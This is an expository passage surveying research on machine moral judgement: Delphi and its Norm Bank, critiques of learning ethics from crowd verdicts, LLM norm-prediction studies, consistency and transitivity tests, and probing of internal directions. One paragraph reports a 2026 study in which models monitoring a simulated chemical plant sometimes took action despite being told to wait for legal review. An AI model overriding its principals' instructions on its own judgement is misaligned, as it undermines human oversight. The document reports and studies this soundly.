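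Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as academic philosophers, also relabelled 100 random examples from each of these three parts. They disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the utilitarian pairs, and thought 17% of those pairs and 8% of the deontology examples needed more context. They found that a model could answer 18% of the deontology examples using only information about what is physically impossible.

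The 19% is weaker evidence of bad labels than it seems, because the crowdworkers ranked each pair from the viewpoint of a typical American, and a degree in philosophy gives no special insight into what typical Americans enjoy. The objection about the theories is correct regardless of that figure. A high score on the utilitarian part shows that a model can predict which events people find pleasant, but not that it judges acts as a utilitarian would.

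### Delphi and its Norm Bank

The best-known model trained on such data is Delphi, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021. Visitors typed in a situation and received a verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports over four million queries. The final version of the study, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

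Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million judgements from four earlier datasets.

| Source | Judgements | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | rules of thumb about everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | online posts, labelled for offensive implications |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | short scenarios from the common-sense part |

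Many of the 1.7 million judgements in the Norm Bank were made by rewriting others, so it contains far fewer separate opinions. For example, a program took the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and swapped "kind" for "rude" to produce a false statement that Delphi should reject. It also added contexts to actions and turned statements into questions.

The researchers built Delphi from UNICORN, a language model with 11 billion parameters that had already had extra training on questions about everyday knowledge. Moral judgement needs such knowledge because, for example, judging a request that a child touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that this is dangerous. Training on the Norm Bank took about 72 hours. For each situation, Delphi produces a class (good, neutral or bad) and a phrase such as "it's rude".

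To test Delphi, Jiang and colleagues showed crowdworkers its answers to 1,000 examples it had not seen in training. Three workers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority accepted 92.8% of the answers. GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples in its prompt and 82.8% with them. The newer GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that language models need explicit moral teaching. Their comparison of Delphi with GPT-3 only partly supports this, because Delphi had trained on a huge number of items in the same format and from the same sources as the test. Giving GPT-3 a few examples raised its score by 22.6 percentage points, so much of its deficit may have come from not being shown what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Delphi reached 86.9% when trained on only 0.1% of the data, fewer than 2,000 items. Judging whether an answer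 is plausible is also a more lenient test than comparing it with people's own verdicts.

### Context and its limits

Delphi is good at adjusting its verdicts to small changes in context:

- killing a bear: "it's wrong"
- killing a bear to save a child: "it's okay"
- killing a bear to please a child: "it's wrong"
- exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child: "it's wrong"

Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with contexts of varying complexity to test whether Delphi adjusts its judgements to context. When an added context changed people's judgements, Delphi's always changed in the same direction, and by the same amount 74.5% of the time.

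Delphi's answers treat killing a bear as excusable when it saves a child, although no one gave the model that exception as a rule. Nor can anyone identify the exception by inspecting its 11 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues call the rules behind human moral judgement "still largely mysterious".

A test for bias combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of them, most often when the statements concerned poor or homeless people or people from certain countries, such as North Korea. When "have" was changed to "should have", the figure fell to 0.2%. "Have" can refer to the rights people enjoy in practice or the rights they are owed, so the drop suggests that many of the contradictions came from the first reading.

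The researchers counted every disagreement as an error because they assumed that all groups have all these rights. Few readers will object to this normative premise, but it did not come from the Norm Bank. The researchers then asked crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the website, many of them about race, gender or other identities. Delphi+, a model also trained on these corrections, disagreed with 0.7% of the statements in the first wording and 0.1% in the second.

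Delphi's judgements reflect some foreign customs but not others. The model classifies greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it classifies eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

Delphi also makes mistakes that people rarely would, especially about unusual requests such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". To reduce these errors, Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid system that splits a request into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole, the parts and several paraphrases. It adds verdicts based on ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Then it looks for a large set of verdicts with few contradictions and takes the majority view within that set. The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on difficult queries and 2% worse on the Norm Bank. It can show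 which verdicts led to its answer, but people wrote the rules it uses.

### The appeal to Rawls

Jiang and colleagues call their approach "bottom-up" because it starts from examples instead of principles, and they trace it to Rawls's 1951 decision procedure. They give two reasons for it. First, abstract rules conflict. Someone who lies to protect a loved one's feelings breaks one rule to keep another, and a machine given only the two rules cannot tell which matters more. Second, learning from many people's verdicts reduces the influence of the researchers' own values.

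The resemblance is only partial. The Norm Bank relies on crowdworkers, mainly educated white Americans, who often judged a single line of text, rather than on Rawls's competent judges. Delphi also supplies none of the principles that Rawls was looking for. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowds share prejudices, so they want to move towards Rawls's reflective equilibrium and offer the hybrid system as a first step.

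### What a model of p(judgement | situation) can do

Soon after Delphi went online, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, criticised the whole project. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, then extended the criticism to similar models. They began with what the training does. If sₙ is a situation and jₙ the judgement someone gave on it, training looks for the model with the lowest value of

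−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ),

where p(j | s) is the probability the model gives to judgement j in situation s.

Suppose that 60 of 100 people call ignoring a friend's phone call rude and 40 call it okay. A model that gives "rude" a probability of 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.85 per person. At 0.6 the penalty falls to 0.67, the lowest possible. The ideal model therefore reproduces the poll, including any mistakes in it. Talat and colleagues argue that the model can at best mimic the particular population that supplied the labels, at the time it supplied them. A system that prints only "it's rude" doesn't show that 40 people disagreed or who the 100 were.

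Talat and colleagues made several further objections:

- **The data mix different kinds of judgement.** Delphi says "it's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral.
- **An average is the wrong target.** The average of many guesses at the weight of an ox can be close to the truth, because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral questions have no such check, and in parts of Europe the majority is hostile to Roma people.
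- **Diversity becomes a defect.** A survey should include conflicting opinions, but a guide to conduct that includes them contradicts itself.
- **Nobody answers for the verdict.** Moral views change through argument, and people cannot argue with Delphi or hold it to account.

Their most ambitious claim is that any model producing moral judgements is normative, even if its makers don't intend it to be. A moral judgement ranks some actions or states of the world above others, so they argue that producing one creates or reinforces a norm.

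### The reply, and what each side establishes

In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi predicts the judgements of US participants and does not prescribe moral truth. They publish the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents, and say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They answer the objection that morality is too personal to teach to machines by citing research in law, anthropology and psychology that has found widespread agreement on some matters.

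Talat and colleagues are right about the limit, which follows from the training method and applies equally to Noothigattu's models of voters and every other model fitted to people's verdicts. They are less convincing when they say that every output phrased as a verdict is normative. An anthropologist who writes "it is rude to point with one finger" in a chapter on local manners is reporting a norm, and readers understand that.

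A few extra words can make clear whose judgements a model predicts. The Allen Institute for AI demonstrated models trained on Scruples, another dataset of judgements about anecdotes. The demonstration describes one model as predicting which of two actions is less ethical "according to the average user on Mechanical Turk", Amazon's marketplace for crowdwork. Delphi's "it's wrong" leaves out that qualification, and naming the system after an oracle makes its answers sound more authoritative.

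The defence by Jiang and colleagues works for Delphi as a research instrument, but not for all its uses. They also used it to choose the more moral sentences for computer-written stories, and other researchers used it to steer characters in text games away from harmful acts. In both cases, researchers chose to treat predictions of American crowdworkers' judgements as a standard of conduct. That choice may be sensible for a game, but the 92.8% figure does not justify it.

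### Predicting the average opinion

General language models have since learned to predict moral and social judgements without a dataset built for that purpose. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them with individual people. The study used 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with one of 15 situations, such as a job interview or a church. In January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each model estimated the average American rating of every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the five estimates.

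| Model | Average distance from the American average | People with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

People could answer only in whole numbers. When the researchers rounded the models' estimates too, the models still did better than 96.0% to 99.6% of people.

But the people had a different task from the model, because they gave their own ratings. Suppose half of a population rates an act 3 and the other half rates it 7. The average is 5, so every person is 2 points away from it, even if they all know exactly how opinion is divided. A model that answers 5 has no error. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is already an estimate of a shared standard. That is partly true, but the model still has an advantage.

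A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, asked 320 people and six models to estimate the average ratings. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme answers even though they were estimating an average.

### Errors the models share

The models in the first study tended to make the same mistakes. All four rated mumbling at the cinema much less acceptable than people did, perhaps because mumbling sounds bad in general, even though it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymns and scripture. Two of the other models also rated it too low, but GPT-5 rated it too high.

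Across all the scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of about 0.49. This limits what anyone can gain by combining models. If n models have errors of the same typical size and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

times that of one model. With four models and ρ = 0.49, this is 0.79. Independent errors would give 0.5. Even an unlimited number of models could not bring it below 0.7.

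The follow-up found the same pattern. Averaging many people's judgements helped a lot because their mistakes differed, but averaging several models' helped little. Combining people and models worked best.

### One country and ninety

Language models can be accurate about Americans without being accurate about differences between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against the earlier survey of everyday norms in 90 societies.

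The models underestimated the differences between societies. For each scenario, the spread of their estimates across societies was, on average, 43% to 49% of the spread in the societies' average survey ratings. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. The correlation between estimates and survey results across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation.

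The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. Asking in the local language helped a little. When the question named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States was second closest.

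A model could do well in one country by learning which acts suit which settings, such as laughter at a party but not at a funeral. Predicting how countries differ also requires knowing, for example, how much weight each society gives to purity or liberty. The models' failure suggests that they have not learned these weights well, but Eriksson and colleagues note that the models may have information that the prompts did not bring out, or may be bad at turning it into numbers.

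Opinions within a society also differ more than the models predict. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared people's and models' answers about how bystanders react when someone breaks a norm. All the models' answers varied less than people's, and the models expected intervention more often than people did.

### Adding written principles

Developers now combine the judgement a model learns from text with written principles. Anthropic, for example, published *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for its general-access models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it in training to produce synthetic examples and rank responses. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons, but otherwise relies mostly on broad principles, which the model has to apply to particular cases using its learned judgement.

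## Testing whether language models follow moral principles, from 2022

A language model's moral judgements, learned from text, may follow consistent principles or a collection of loosely related habits that usually produce acceptable answers. Since 2022, researchers have tried to find out which by questioning models, grading their reasoning and examining the numbers inside them.

### Psychologists' questionnaires for Delphi

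Delphi learned from individual moral verdicts without being given a moral theory. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır reasoned in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) that if Delphi could judge new situations, it must have learned some general principles. To identify these principles, they adapted three questionnaires that psychologists had designed for people.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Delphi's result |
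|---|---|---|
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale | whether morality rests on individual rights, on the group or on the sacred | autonomy first, then divinity, then community |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | the importance of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | care and fairness highest, loyalty lowest |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | whether everyone's welfare counts equally, and whether harm is justified for a greater good | full agreement with the first idea, none with the second |

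People answer these questionnaires on six- or seven-point scales, but Delphi could only classify a statement as good, bad or neutral. Fraser and colleagues therefore turned each statement in the first questionnaire into ten differently worded prompts and added up the results. Delphi agreed with every concrete statement in the second questionnaire, so the researchers separated the five values by measuring how firmly it rejected mild opposites, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history."

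The resulting profile resembles that of young, educated, liberal Americans, who probably supplied most of Delphi's training data. If the profile describes principles that Delphi follows, it should also predict Delphi's verdicts on other cases, but the results were mixed. The profile implies that Delphi will condemn sacrificing one person to save others, and Delphi did so in nine of ten dilemmas, all except the diverted trolley. The profile also implies that Delphi will tolerate acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating its dead dog, but Delphi condemned all five of those.

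Delphi also condemned 11 of 16 acts that were merely unconventional, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. A much cruder rule, that anything violent, disgusting or odd is wrong, predicts Delphi's judgements about the sacrifices as well as the profile does, and its judgements about the other cases better.

Some of Delphi's answers also contradicted each other. It rejected both the claim that following tradition can never be wrong and the claim that following tradition may be wrong. It scored 10 out of 10 for the idea that conformity to scripture makes an act right, but 3.5 for the same idea about religious tradition. Averaging these two scores would suggest a moderate respect for religion, which neither score shows.

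*AI Psychometrics* reports that other early models, by contrast, put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do. That might reflect the text they learned from. But a model that agrees with nearly everything, as Delphi did at first, would also score high on the values that moderate Americans rate lower.

### High correlations and changes of wording

Another approach is to compare a model's ratings of particular acts with people's, instead of using questionnaires. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's average ratings of 464 moral scenarios, taken from five published papers. In one scenario, quoted in *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026), someone pushes an amputee in front of a train because the amputee made them uncomfortable.

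A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and it can be high when a model gets only the easy distinctions right. Suppose half the scenarios are atrocities that people rate around −3 and half are good deeds that they rate around +3. Within each half, people's average ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1. A model rates the two halves around −3 and +3 as well, but within each half its ratings vary at random. The correlation is then

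3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9,

although the model cannot tell a bad atrocity from a worse one. Models do seem to have more trouble once the easy cases are gone. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared people's and models' judgements of real dilemmas and found that the models matched people where people largely agreed, but not where people were divided. The models also appealed to a narrower range of values.

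As with ETHICS, the published scenarios may have been in the models' training data. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 scenarios from earlier research and collected new ratings from people and models. With the new wording, the models' ratings matched people's significantly less closely, by an amount that varied from model to model. Schröder and colleagues advise psychologists who want to replace human participants with a language model to check how well its responses match people's for each new experiment.

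A small change of wording can alter the moral facts. "He sold his brother a car" describes an ordinary sale, but "He sold his brother's car" may describe a theft. A model that follows principles should change its verdict in such cases and keep it when only the presentation changes. Oh and Demberg (2025) tested the second requirement in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to shift models' choices, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold.

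Similar shifts occur when a model has to act. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine recent models in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, the model monitors a chemical plant and detects a leak. It has been told to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that only immediate action will prevent a spill. The researchers wrote five versions of each task with the same facts and figures, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of seriousness. In the worst case, the rate at which a model took the action differed by 99 percentage points between versions. None of the nine models was consistent across all three tasks.

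This is strong evidence against a stable rule in those cases, though 99 points is the largest shift, not a typical one. Wording also affects people's choices, as Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment showed.

### Can a model's choices form a ranking?

Many of the models of moral judgement described so far give each value a weight, and a language model might do something similar. If it does, its choices should be consistent with a ranking. Suppose a model judges betraying a friend worse than insulting a judge, insulting a judge worse than damaging a temple, and damaging a temple worse than betraying a friend. No ranking fits these choices. If we gave each act a number for how wrong it is, the number for betrayal would have to be higher than itself.

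Choices without such loops are called transitive, meaning that if x is worse than y and y is worse than z, then x is worse than z.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for loops in the choices of five models. They used violations of seven principles (physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity), described in one sentence each and set at six levels of severity. At each level, every model chose the worse violation in each of the 21 possible pairs of principles. Each pair appeared in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. The researchers measured how firm each choice was from the probabilities the model gave to the answers "1" and "2", so they did not have to repeat the questions.

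A model can be unsure and still have a ranking, so the researchers applied three standards.

| Standard | Sets of choices that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed with a probability of at least 0.5 in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The last standard allows a model to draw on different rankings at different times, as a divided population would, but it is still demanding. If every ranking places A as worse than B and B as worse than C, then every ranking also places A as worse than C. A model that always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, but judges A worse than C only half the time, meets the first standard and fails the last.

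The first row of results is better than it looks, although Wasson and colleagues present the results as a failure. If a model decided all 21 pairs by tossing a coin, there would be 2²¹ = 2,097,152 equally likely outcomes, and only 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 of them would form a ranking. About one set in 416 would pass by chance. A single loop is enough to fail a set, even if it involves acts that the model considers almost equally bad. The models' choices therefore contain a lot of order, and GPT-5.2's contain the most, with 10 of its 12 sets meeting the first standard and 6 the second.

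More damagingly, the order depended on which option in each pair came first. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the two options changed the ranking or the loops. At one level of severity, the swap moved physical harm from worst to second least bad in Grok's ranking of the seven violations.

All this disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom, much like most people's. For three of these models, the average ranking matched none of the sets it came from. An invented example with two sets shows how this can happen.

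| Probability of choosing | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as worse than B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B as worse than C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| A as worse than C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the first set, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. The second set contains a loop in the opposite direction. Yet the averages give a ranking with no loop, in which A is worst, followed by C and then B.

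The researchers had to read the probabilities before the model did any reasoning, so the test applies only to answers given without it. Models that reason before answering might be more consistent. Passing the test would not show that a model weighs moral values, because a model that ranked sentences by how shocking their vocabulary is would also never produce a loop. A system with fixed weights must at least be transitive, so a researcher who wants to know the weights should check for transitivity before reporting an average.

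### Good answers without understanding

Even a consistent model might not respond to the right things. In 2026 Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguished moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Mikhail used competence and performance to explain why people with sound principles sometimes give poor verdicts, whereas Haas and colleagues worry that a system may give good verdicts without having the principles.

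They named three difficulties in testing for competence, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university. First, a model may imitate moral reasoning from its training text, which includes the standard test questions along with expert commentary. The remedy is to write questions unlike any in that text. One of theirs concerns an artificial insemination with very unusual family relationships. A model that only matched patterns might treat it as incest, although the usual objections to incest may not apply.

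Second, morality has many dimensions, and whether a fact matters depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose varying many facts, both relevant and irrelevant, to see which ones change a model's answer. This part of their proposal could reveal the most about a model's rules. It resembles using the accidental collision and the poisoning by post to separate rules about intention from rules about contact.

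The third difficulty is pluralism. Moral standards differ between cultures and areas of life, so no single set of answers is correct for all of them. Haas and colleagues think clever test design cannot solve this, and suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

Few existing tests meet these demands. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models. Three quarters of the papers compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, and 41% checked whether verdicts were consistent. Almost all described cases in a way that already picked out the morally relevant facts. *Position* (2026) adds that tests of which values a model holds do not check whether it can work out what those values require in practice.

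### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find the relevant facts themselves. Six models and a group of lay people read short cases. For each case, they listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a verdict, and named any further information needed. Other lay people then compared the answers in pairs, without being told which came from a model.

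The first experiment used 12 cases from earlier research, which about 590 people judged. No model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five tasks, and each model did better on at least one. The second experiment used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories. These cases mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. This time, three of the six models were significantly worse than lay people at finding the relevant features.

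The results come as coefficients, β, from a statistical model of paired comparisons. The chance that a judge prefers a language model's answer to a lay person's is 1 / (1 + e^−β), which gives these figures for the task of finding relevant features:

| | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
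| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The change that Kilov and colleagues call a "striking reversal" was a reversal for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, but even the largest difference is moderate. The new cases also differed from the old in several ways, so the models may have done worse because of the irrelevant details, the plainer language, or the unfamiliar stories. Testing the models on the same new cases with and without the irrelevant details would help separate these explanations. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

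The judges are another weak point. Kilov and colleagues also collected answers from professional moral philosophers, and the judges did not prefer these to the lay people's answers on any task. Philosophers may be no better at these tasks, or lay judges may be unable to recognise better reasoning. *A moral Turing test* found that readers' agreement with a moral justification depended partly on its length, its typing errors and whether they thought a machine had written it. To avoid relying on judges, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes checking only whether a model picks out the same moral features when irrelevant details change. This removes the need for a correct answer, but a model that always overlooked the same fact would pass.

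Seth Lazar, who co-wrote the Kilov study, has since argued for a more favourable view. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examined MoReBench, a test for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. When leading models analysed a sample of 100 dilemmas freely, they covered 68% to 72% of these points, weighted by importance. When asked to write such a list themselves, as the philosophers had, they covered 84% to 89%.

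This is good evidence that an essay can leave out considerations that a model can identify. It is weaker evidence that models are skilled at moral reasoning, because the measure hardly separates strong models from weak ones. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86% of the points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Naming many considerations is also easier than deciding which should prevail, and a list leaves out the weights and exceptions that are part of an ethical system.

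### Directions inside a model

Even a well-argued answer may not show what produced the verdict, just as the people in Mikhail's experiments failed to state principles that would generate their own verdicts. With a language model, researchers can also examine its internal computations.

At each stage of processing, a language model represents a text as a long list of numbers. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of those numbers. To build one, a researcher collects sentences about moral matters and sentences about neutral ones, records the numbers for each, and finds weights that make the sum high for the moral sentences and low for the neutral ones. If the same weights also separate new sentences, the numbers contain information about whether a sentence concerns morality. If each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, the weights define a direction, and moral sentences lie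 further along it than neutral ones.

In 2022 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral direction" of this general kind in the early language models BERT and GPT-3. According to Fraser and colleagues, a phrase's position along this direction matched people's ratings of how socially acceptable it was. This showed that models trained only to predict text had learned information about approval. But a single direction gives only how much approval a phrase gets, and many different rules could produce the same results.

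Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of six values: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The probes' directions would all be the same if a model only detected that a sentence was about morality, and at right angles if it represented the values as unrelated. In the small open models tested, the average angle between directions was about 75°, versus about 89° for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. The moral values therefore share something that those concepts do not, though Reblitz-Richardson allows that this could be emotional charge rather than morality.

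The sample was small, with only 64 sentences to fit each probe's 2,048 weights and constant. A weighted sum of 2,048 features has a VC dimension of 2,049, so a probe could fit almost any labelling of 64 sentences, including a random one. Only its success on new sentences counts as evidence, and there were 16 of those for each value. The study also found no sign of the two groups that some psychologists predict, one of values that protect individuals and one of values that bind communities. But six values can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a one-in-ten chance of arising by luck.

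The study then tested 300 dilemmas in which two values conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. Probes distinguished the dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94% accuracy. The direction for a conflict between care and authority, for example, lay partly in the plane formed by the directions for care and authority. The overlap was 2.7 times as large as for mismatched pairs of values, but most of the dilemma's direction lay outside the plane.

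Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent the tension between values rather than a verdict already reached. The probes do not quite establish this, because they learned to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences and may have picked up on how dramatic the dilemmas are. It would be more informative to compare dilemmas with sentences in which care and authority both matter but do not conflict. The probes also did not have to predict which value wins, which a rule for resolving the conflict would determine.

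### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use to produce its answers. A direction in the model's activity may reliably indicate whether a sentence describes a wrong without affecting the answer, just as nicotine stains predict lung cancer without causing it. To test whether the direction affects the answers, a researcher has to change the model's activity along it and see whether they change.

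Cho and colleagues studied whether models confuse different kinds of good. They took 17 sentences describing acts from very bad to very good, and wrote four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the ratings from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of a correct sentence about paying for clean water in villages hit by drought at 9.29.

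Closed commercial models did not make this mistake about grammar, but some made a similar one about money, assigning a higher value to an object such as a wristwatch if it appeared in a sentence about a good deed.

Cho and colleagues found a moral direction by subtracting a model's average activity for 48 bad acts from its average activity for 48 good ones. When they reversed the activity along that direction while the model rated grammar and prices, its ratings became more accurate, so the moral direction had been influencing answers to non-moral questions. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change. The researchers reversed the activity because merely removing it had no reliable effect on moral ratings in preliminary checks, but reversal may put a model into a state that it would never reach by itself.

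Moral content affected Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings, but grammar had almost no effect on its moral ratings, which had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Comparing only the moral ratings would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Experiments of this kind could supply the evidence Quine wanted, beyond the acceptance and rejection of sentences. To find out whether a model condemns a punch because the harm is intended or because it is done by contact, a researcher could look for a direction for each, reverse them one at a time, and see which reversal changes the verdict. If only reversing the direction for intention changed it, that would be good evidence that intention guides the model's verdicts and does not merely fit them. It would not show that intention guides the people whose judgements the model learned from.

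## Can a model of moral judgements show what is right?

Suppose researchers could use a model of one population's moral judgements to fully answer both the prediction question and the rules question. Whether the model would also show what is right depends on what moral judgements are, and philosophers disagree about that.

### The naturalistic fallacy

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that a model of moral judgements would not show what is right. They say that designers who treat observed values as correct ones commit the naturalistic fallacy. They discuss machines that learn values by observing people, such as Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter to learn conversation from other users. Some users sent Tay racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in kind, and Microsoft ended the experiment.

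G. E. Moore coined the phrase "naturalistic fallacy" in 1903. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* illustrates the supposed mistake with someone who infers that drinking beer is good because it is pleasant. Moore held that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define in other terms. His main argument was that we can always sensibly ask, "I know it is pleasant, but is it good?" If "good" simply meant "pleasant", that question should sound as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. The same argument applies to defining "good" as "approved by most people".

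W. K. Frankena replied in 1939 that the inference about beer is not a fallacy in the ordinary sense. It leaves out a premise, "whatever is pleasant is good", and is valid once that premise is added. Moore's open-question argument also has a weakness. Water is H₂O, but before modern chemistry people who understood the word "water" could have wondered whether it was. Goodness might likewise be identical to some natural property, even if the meaning of "good" does not reveal it.

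These replies do little to weaken Kim and colleagues' argument, which uses "naturalistic fallacy" in another sense. According to PhilPapers' *the naturalistic fallacy*, philosophers have applied the phrase to defining moral concepts in non-moral terms, to identifying moral properties with natural ones, and to deriving an "ought" from wholly non-moral premises. Kim and colleagues mean the last of these, the is-ought gap. They accept that a premise such as "machines ought to have our values no matter what" would close the gap, but ask what facts could justify it. They also don't think that collecting data only from unbiased people is enough. Experiments have found biases in professional philosophers too, and choosing good data requires a principle that the data cannot provide.

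### Principles from philosophy, facts from data

Their alternative is to state ethical principles in logic and use machine learning only to find out facts. One of the principles, which they adapt from Kant, is that people's reasons for an act must be consistent with everyone acting in the same way for the same reasons. Let C(a) stand for the reasons that apply to a person a, and A(a) for the act. The plan "if C, do A" passes only if

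◇ₐP[∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)].

The part in square brackets describes a world where everyone does A when C applies to them, C still applies to a, and a does A. P means that such a world is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe this.

A man might steal a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole under those conditions, shops would install better security and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test. How shops would react is a question of fact, which a survey of shop owners could help to answer. Similarly, an ambulance driver's plan to use the siren on every trip because it is faster fails if other drivers would start ignoring sirens if every ambulance did the same.

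Kim and colleagues add a principle of respect for other people's autonomy and a principle of maximising utility among the acts that pass the other tests. Popular opinion matters here only as a fact about the situation in which someone acts. In some countries, drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, and the drivers already on it expect this and make room. Where people consider it wrong, other drivers don't expect it and it may cause a crash. A self-driving car could use a model of local norms to determine which kind of country it is in. Where people disapprove, the car should wait for a gap because other drivers won't expect it to pull out, so waiting is safer.

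Kim and colleagues derive their principles from what they call the universality of reason. On this view, if I think certain reasons justify an act, consistency requires me to accept that they justify it for anyone else to whom they apply. Kim and colleagues do not defend this foundation in the paper and refer readers to the Kantian literature.

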